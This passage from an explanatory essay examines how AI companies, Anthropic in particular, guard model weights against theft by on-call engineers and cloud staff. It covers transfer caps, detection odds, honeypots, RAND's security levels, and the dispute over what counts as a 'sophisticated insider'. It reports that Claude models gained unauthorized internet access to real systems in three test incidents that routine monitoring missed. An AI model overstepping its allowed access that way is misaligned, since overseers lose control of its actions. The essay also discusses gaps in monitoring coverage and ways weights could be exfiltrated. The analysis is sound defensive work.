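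Approved transfers are another gap. A company that serves a new 2 TB model from ten regions has to send 20 TB to other data centers, far more than any useful cap would allow. It has to exempt those transfers from the cap, and an operator who can change their destination can use the exemption to steal the weights. The release system should therefore encrypt the weights and send them only to a fixed list of destinations. Anthropic has a related control that blocks staff from writing weights to cloud storage outside its perimeter.

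Logs and crash dumps can create the same problem if the company exempts them from the cap so that engineers can always get them during an outage. Ordinary measurements can have a low cap of their own, and full dumps should stay inside the protected network.

### Slow enough to notice

A slow theft is only useful to the company if somebody is likely to notice it. If the chance of noticing is the same every day, then:

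chance of noticing in time = 1 − (1 − daily chance)<sup>days</sup>

| Daily chance of noticing | Theft takes 44 hours | 12 days | 185 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 17% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 11% | 84% |
| 10% | 18% | 72% | Almost certain |

Brown and colleagues use 0.1% in their estimates because they assume a thief would try to avoid notice. At that rate, even a six-month theft would usually succeed. The real chance is unknown and is probably higher for faster thefts, but the table shows why a company still needs monitoring even with a low cap.

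The response to a theft that takes 27 minutes has to be automatic. A host that suddenly sends far more data than usual should lose its outside connection before anyone investigates. A false alarm does little harm if other hosts can take over the disconnected host's traffic. This kind of alarm suits inference hosts because they do one job, although their traffic varies a lot with demand.

Session recordings are more useful for investigating a theft than for stopping one. They should be stored where operators can't access them. With only twenty emergency sessions a week, as in the earlier example, reviewers can check every recording against the approval record and the amount of data the host sent. A login without an open incident should trigger an alert immediately.

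Decoy files, called honeypots, can catch someone who is looking around the servers. The security team might put a file whose name suggests it is an unreleased model on a storage server where no program has any reason to read it, and set an alarm to go off if anyone opens it. Anthropic lists honeypots among its controls. Decoys work best against intruders who don't know the system. An experienced operator may already know which files are real, so the security team shouldn't tell the on-call staff where the decoys are.

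An *insider-risk program* brings together security, personnel and legal staff to consider warning signs that might mean little separately. For example, an engineer who has just resigned may start requesting access to another team's hosts. Changes in how people use their access are usually better evidence than their private circumstances. At Twitter, Alzabarah's 5,502 lookups in a day were a much clearer warning than his worries about his family's future.

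### How quickly do companies notice?

The cases described earlier are not very encouraging. Twitter confronted Alzabarah about six months after he began looking up users. Anthropic learned of its contractors' misuse from an outsider, and it learned of its unmonitored agent from the deleted jobs.

Anthropic also missed a problem in its safety tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents, after an error in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi observes that Anthropic found this only in a large review prompted by events at OpenAI, and he doubts that it would notice other misbehavior. He writes that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, but a letter from Rep. Casar's office gives that figure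 as the number of test runs Anthropic reviewed, so the access was probably less common. His main point still holds, because Anthropic's routine monitoring didn't catch the incidents.

These cases can't establish a typical detection time because there are few of them, only some involved insiders, and none was a theft of weights. They also leave out thefts that nobody noticed, which makes companies look quicker to detect theft than they are.

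### "Eyes on everything"

The central records that Anthropic plans to search for suspicious behavior by staff or models are part of what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, which it aims to move toward by January 1, 2027. Anthropic wants to prevent theft and sabotage, and to be sure that nobody, including a model, has manipulated its training. The goal was still open on October 19, 2026.

ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's monitoring that summer covered some kinds of internal AI traffic completely but others very lightly. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in a category where the monitor read 0.2% of the traffic. If 20 suspicious sessions fell into that category, the monitor would have about a 4% chance of reading even one. After filtering, researchers reviewed around 50 cases a week by hand.

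Anthropic's stated goal is about AI development, so it may not cover every repair of an inference host, and the records might not include a cloud provider's technicians. In October, Anthropic added two goals, due by July 2027, for physical security in data centers and for the security of its computing platform. It added them because it is building more of its own data centers and running more software directly on hardware.

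### Objections from the people being watched

Monitoring can expose the data it is meant to protect. A session recording may contain users' conversations or a password, and a central archive of recordings would be a valuable target for attackers. In February 2026, Anthropic's AI monitor for Claude Code checked at least a tenth of the code changes and commands for over 90% of employees. A small minority had opted out, some because they worked with user data that the monitor couldn't yet protect properly. That is a good reason, but it means the monitor doesn't cover some of the most sensitive work. It would be better to encrypt recordings of that work and require two people to open one.

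False suspicion is a serious problem for insider-risk programs. If one of 1,000 employees is a thief, a program that flags the thief and 1% of everyone else will flag about ten innocent people. Some might be flagged because they work odd hours or have relatives abroad, both of which are common in a follow-the-sun rotation. An alert should therefore lead to a quiet check of the records, and a person should decide what happens next.

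Employees may also fear that the company will use security records to measure their productivity or to find out who spoke to a journalist. The company can ease some of this fear by recording everything on inference hosts and much less elsewhere, telling staff what it records, and banning managers from using the records for anything except security. Some countries require employers to consult staff representatives before introducing monitoring, so the rules may have to differ between offices.

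Good records can also protect employees. When weights leak, everyone who had access to them is a suspect, and an engineer with a complete recording of their session can show what they did. Brown and colleagues tested a hidden mark in the weights that identifies which server a copy came from and when. The mark survived ordinary further training, though they didn't test it against a thief trying to remove it. If each server's copy had a different mark, investigators could clear the engineers who had never logged in to the server the leaked copy came from.

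## What do AI companies promise, and whose staff do the promises cover?

Outsiders can't watch a company's session recordings or test its approval system, so they mostly have to judge its security by what it publishes. A promise to protect model weights is hard to assess unless the company says which attackers it intends to stop. The definition of a single word can determine whether those attackers include an on-call engineer or a technician who works for the cloud provider.

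### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop. The last column of the table applies these levels to operators.

| Level | Attacker | What this means for operators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Very little |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Someone may steal an operator's login |
| 3 | Organized criminals and insiders | An operator may be the thief |
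| 4 | Leading governments' hackers, in a routine operation | A government may recruit or pressure an operator |
| 5 | The most capable governments, in a top-priority operation | The same, with years to prepare and almost unlimited money |

For level 5, RAND imagines an attack by about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The full budget would be enough to offer each of the 60 on-call engineers in the earlier example more than $16 million. No salary protects against a bribe of that size, so a company aiming for level 5 has to make sure that one or two corrupt operators can't take the weights.

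### A data center with one-way links

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a building design meant to reach level 5. It divides the site into strictly separated parts and connects them with *data diodes*, devices that physically let data travel in only one direction. RAND wants the hardware and software to have as few features as possible, and engineers to prove mathematically that the most important components behave as specified. The design also keeps the software fixed and allows few people to enter.

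Customers have to send requests in and get answers out, so a site like this would presumably need separate links for each direction. An on-call engineer elsewhere could receive error counts over an outgoing link but would have no way to log in. These constraints suggest a repair routine roughly like this:

1. A host fails. Software inside the building restarts it, and if that doesn't work, switches it off and brings a spare into service.
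2. A fault code leaves over the outgoing link.
3. Technicians replace the whole machine on their next scheduled visit. The drives never leave the building.
4. If the fault is in the software, engineers reproduce it on an identical machine elsewhere that holds dummy weights.
5. They test and sign a new version, and authorized staff install it in person.

Hardware faults would be manageable at a small site. At the rate given earlier, about two hardware interruptions a day per 1,000 hosts, a site with 50 hosts would have about three a month. Six spare machines would cover about two months of failures on average, even if no failed host recovered after a restart.

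Fixed software would be harder to maintain. In 2025, Anthropic reversed the setting behind the stray Thai characters eight days after introducing it. If the software were fixed, each correction or security fix would require a new signed version and probably a visit. Limited connectivity would also make it difficult for a model to search the web or use a customer's other programs.

RAND says these constraints make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and trial deployments. Customers in those fields may accept an older model with fewer features if nobody can steal it or tamper with it. RAND also says proven technology is enough to build such a site today. It recommends producing a detailed design and prototypes next, so repair times and costs are still unknown.

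### Whom Anthropic's standard leaves out

Anthropic's security standard for its more dangerous models, ASL-3, defines insiders precisely enough that the definition can be compared with actual jobs. The standard comes from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it aimed to be "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal the weights, including criminal gangs, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and governments using broad, untargeted methods.

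The standard excluded governments that specifically target Anthropic, including by compromising its staff. It also excluded about ten private groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic divided insiders into two groups:

- A *basic insider* has no access to systems that process model weights. The standard covers them.
- A *sophisticated insider* has "persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems. The standard excludes them.

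"Sophisticated" is a confusing term because it describes a person's access, not their skill. By this definition, an engineer on their first shift can be a sophisticated insider while a skilled hacker in the marketing department is a basic one.

The definition closely fits on-call engineers, because an inference host is a system that processes model weights, and an engineer who can ask for a one-hour shell on it can request time-limited access. All 60 engineers in the earlier example would count as sophisticated insiders, including any who never asked for access. Replacing standing access with access on demand would cut their hours of access by 99.2%, but the standard would still cover none of them. To change that, the company would have to remove their ability to request a login, for example by using servers without shells. Even then, it isn't clear whether restarting a host through a proxy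 would count as access.

Anthropic does aim to stop criminal hackers from outside the company, and taking over an engineer's account is an ordinary way for them to get in. Its list of attack methods includes stolen credentials, attacks on cloud providers and coercing employees to help. Many controls against a stolen account, such as requiring a second approver, also make theft harder for the account's real owner. Operators are therefore still subject to controls, but the exclusion means Anthropic doesn't claim those controls are strong enough to stop them.

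Anthropic has explained the exclusions in two ways. In 2025, it left out the most capable governments and private groups because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not help them do much more harm than they already could. This argument is reasonable for a government with its own weapons laboratories, but not for a dishonest engineer, who could sell the weights to a group that needs the help.

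In February 2026, Anthropic kept the exclusion and the definition but gave a more direct reason, saying that stopping sophisticated insiders and the most capable governments would take more investment in security than it had made so far.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic still excluded these insiders from the standard and stated that no leading AI developer could currently stop such attackers, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic expected the problem to get worse because it was adding computing capacity from providers whose security varied, and because AI was improving faster than defenses. Stealing weights was also becoming more attractive because Anthropic was closing the easier ways to misuse or copy its models.

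### What cloud partners have to do

Anthropic depends on other companies' staff to run its models. Its February 2026 report lists Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as directly from Anthropic. A version for the US government runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Every user of that version needs at least a Secret clearance, but this rule doesn't cover the people who repair the servers.

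In 2025, Anthropic required partners to have security controls equivalent to its own. It named nine:

- Three limit who can get in: multi-factor login, permissions based on a person's role, and approval of access to model deployments.
- Three protect the systems themselves: code review by more than one person, checks that nobody has altered the software, and separation between systems.
- Three help detect or prevent abuse: protections against insider threats, audit logs and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in.

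The list is sensible, and the protections against insiders are especially relevant to operators. But "equivalent" is a modest standard, because Anthropic doesn't claim to stop its own sophisticated insiders. A cloud provider could presumably meet the requirement without being able to stop a dishonest hypervisor engineer.

### Is a cloud technician an insider?

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host its models. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, responded there with *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). He argued that Anthropic had promised to stop corporate espionage teams, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could have such teams. If a senior executive ordered a theft, he argued, the team could get almost unlimited physical access to a host. It could, for instance, alter the entry logs or arrange for Anthropic's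 software to start on a machine it had prepared.

Habryka also pointed to Anthropic's paper on confidential inference. Most of the protections it recommends were not standard in data centers, which suggested to him that Anthropic's providers lacked some of them.

He didn't think such a theft was likely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk in the next year at about 6%. He also didn't consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. His main concern was whether the company's written commitments meant anything.

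Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later said privately that a policy update on May 14, 2025, which excluded sophisticated insiders, resolved the concern.

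A second Anthropic employee replied, whom Habryka calls Holden, presumably Holden Karnofsky, who works on the company's safety policy. He thought it natural to treat anyone with authorized access as an insider, whoever employs them, and cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. People with authorized access are hard to defend against for much the same reasons at any company, and their employers have their own reasons to vet them and limit their numbers.

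Karnofsky's other argument was about risk. He worried mainly about individuals or small terrorist groups using the models, and he didn't think theft by a large cloud company would noticeably increase that danger. He also doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft with AI at its current level.

Habryka found this use of "insider" very unnatural. He said he had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and that they read the policy as he did. He argued that if a rival's chief executive could count as an insider, Anthropic could give that person unencrypted weights without breaking its policy. He had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, and estimated that under Karnofsky's reading it would cover 2,000 to 3,000.

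Karnofsky disputed the larger number because he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. Habryka answered that the policy referred to access to *systems that process* weights, which far more people have. Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of people authorized to access the weights themselves, and that he didn't know why the policy was worded differently.

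This largely settled the argument about cloud staff in Habryka's favor, because most of them have no such authorization. Karnofsky accepted that the standard covers partners' employees who have physical access to machines but no authorization to access weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them, though he did not know all the details of how it had checked its partners' security. Habryka thought Anthropic was unlikely to have this protection.

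Another participant defended the cloud providers by pointing to Amazon's Nitro servers, which have no login for Amazon's staff. NCC Group had reviewed the servers and found no gap that undermined this claim. Habryka replied that the hardware could not yet withstand people with unlimited physical access. Researchers have defeated protected memory with cheap devices, which supports his point but doesn't show that anybody could copy Claude's weights from a particular data center.

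### What turns on the definition

The table shows whose thefts Anthropic has undertaken to guard against under three readings of "sophisticated insider".

| Person | Anyone with access to the systems, at any company | Only Anthropic's own staff with access to the systems | Anyone authorized to access the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employee with no access to hosts | Covered | Covered | Covered |
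| Anthropic on-call engineer who can log in to hosts but has no permission to read weights | Excluded | Excluded | Covered |
| Cloud provider's hypervisor engineer | Excluded | Covered | Covered, unless authorized |
| Cloud provider's technician | Excluded | Covered | Covered, unless authorized |
| Outside criminal using an engineer's login | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Habryka argued for the middle reading, and Karnofsky had the last column in mind. It is the most demanding for Anthropic because it covers nearly everyone who repairs hosts. To meet it, the company would have to stop people with root access from reading weights without permission, which is very difficult on an ordinary server.

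The more people have access, the more likely it is that at least one of them is willing to steal the weights. If each person has a 0.1% chance of being willing (another invented figure), that likelihood is about 10% with 100 people and about 86% with 2,000.

Habryka preferred to fix the policy by excluding the major cloud providers by name. Otherwise, he suggested that Anthropic replace "insider" with another word, or at least define it clearly. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version. In February 2026, Anthropic again defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, but it did not say whether a partner's employee could be one.

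A company could avoid the argument by listing the jobs its promise covers. Readers would learn much more from "We aim to stop a single on-call engineer, but not two working together" than from "basic" or "sophisticated". A thief could also learn from it how many accomplices are needed, but one who works at the company probably knows already.

### A higher standard that nobody has to meet

Also in February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful company paused while its rivals continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It therefore committed to carrying out its own plans whatever its rivals did, but to following the recommendations only if it could be confident that other relevant developers were following them too.

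Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps this division. For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, the company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It expects to stay well protected but gives no guarantee, because attackers keep adapting.

The recommendations are much stricter and apply in full once AI can replace all of a company's researchers at a competitive cost, or has dramatically sped up AI progress. At that point, Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security close to RAND's level 4. It also recommends that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Companies would have to restrict what employees and contractors, including the chief executive, can do with the models.

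An on-call engineer clearly falls within that recommendation. A cloud provider's technician may not, because Anthropic mentions employees, contractors and "other insiders" but does not make clear whether partners' staff are insiders. The recommendation about weight theft would cover the technician either way, unless the provider belonged to a trustworthy industry-wide safety regime. Companies in such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. This would partly answer Habryka's worry about rivals, because Google and Microsoft could host a rival's model under enforceable rules, but no such regime exists yet.

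Anthropic believes AI could reach this level of research ability as soon as early 2027. A company that waited until then to prepare would be too late, because replacing data centers and login systems takes years.

These commitments are voluntary. Anthropic uses separate compliance documents for legal requirements, such as those in SB 53, California's transparency law for advanced AI. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders from the voluntary commitments therefore doesn't show what the law requires of the company.

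### Isolated systems and Anthropic's own buildings

In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some inference systems on them. The work was part of a long-term project to build a mock research environment under extreme security. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase's deadline from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements first. By October 19, it had listed the controls it would need and begun installing them.

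This is less of a reversal than it seems, because isolating researchers, who constantly need new software and data, is much harder than isolating a finished model that only answers requests. Anthropic may still doubt that it can isolate research within two years. The October plan also differs from RAND's design, because Anthropic had not concentrated on matching physical security and did not commit to fixed software or one-way links.

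Anthropic's new goals for the security of its data centers and computing platform address part of this gap. They belong to a broader list of improvements due by July 1, 2027, and the company aims to complete "a strong majority" of that list. It could therefore meet its target and still miss some of the improvements that matter most for operators.

When Anthropic runs its software on *bare metal*, without a cloud provider's hypervisor, no outside engineer controls the layer beneath that software. Anthropic's staff have to do the provider's work, and in its own buildings the company also has to find technicians. Anthropic can choose and vet all of these people, but many of them will have access to systems that process model weights.

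If "insider" means Anthropic's own staff, as Habryka argues, the standard Anthropic promises to meet covers a technician who works for Google but excludes one who does the same job for Anthropic. By hiring its own technicians, Anthropic could improve its security while reducing the number of people its standard covers.

### What has anybody checked?

Anthropic's statements about operators have very different kinds of support.

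| Statement | Support |
|---|---|
| Anthropic meets general security standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2 | Outside auditors |
| The design of its ASL-3 controls is sound | Outside auditors reviewed an early version and suggested important improvements, according to Anthropic |
| It uses ten named controls to protect weights | Anthropic's own account, with redacted caveats on six of them |
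| ASL-3 protections apply at every cloud provider | Clinton's assurance |
| Cloud staff without authorization can't easily copy the weights | Karnofsky's impression |

The certificates are useful, but they mostly assess how well a company manages security in general. An auditor can confirm that Anthropic reviews its staff's permissions without testing whether an engineer with root access can copy a model. Penetration tests and simulated attacks come closer to testing this, and Anthropic reports using both, but it has an obvious reason not to publish detailed results.

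Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports could help, and the company aims to have independent experts review them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review. According to Zvi, the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and he thought it should next time.

Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company and giving them more access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. By December 15, 2026, it plans to publish a proposal on how governments can support such work, including what access evaluators need and how to protect their independence. These evaluators could check operator access without revealing much to attackers. They could count the people who can log in to a host that holds weights or open its case, note who employs them, and ask one to try to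 copy a dummy model.
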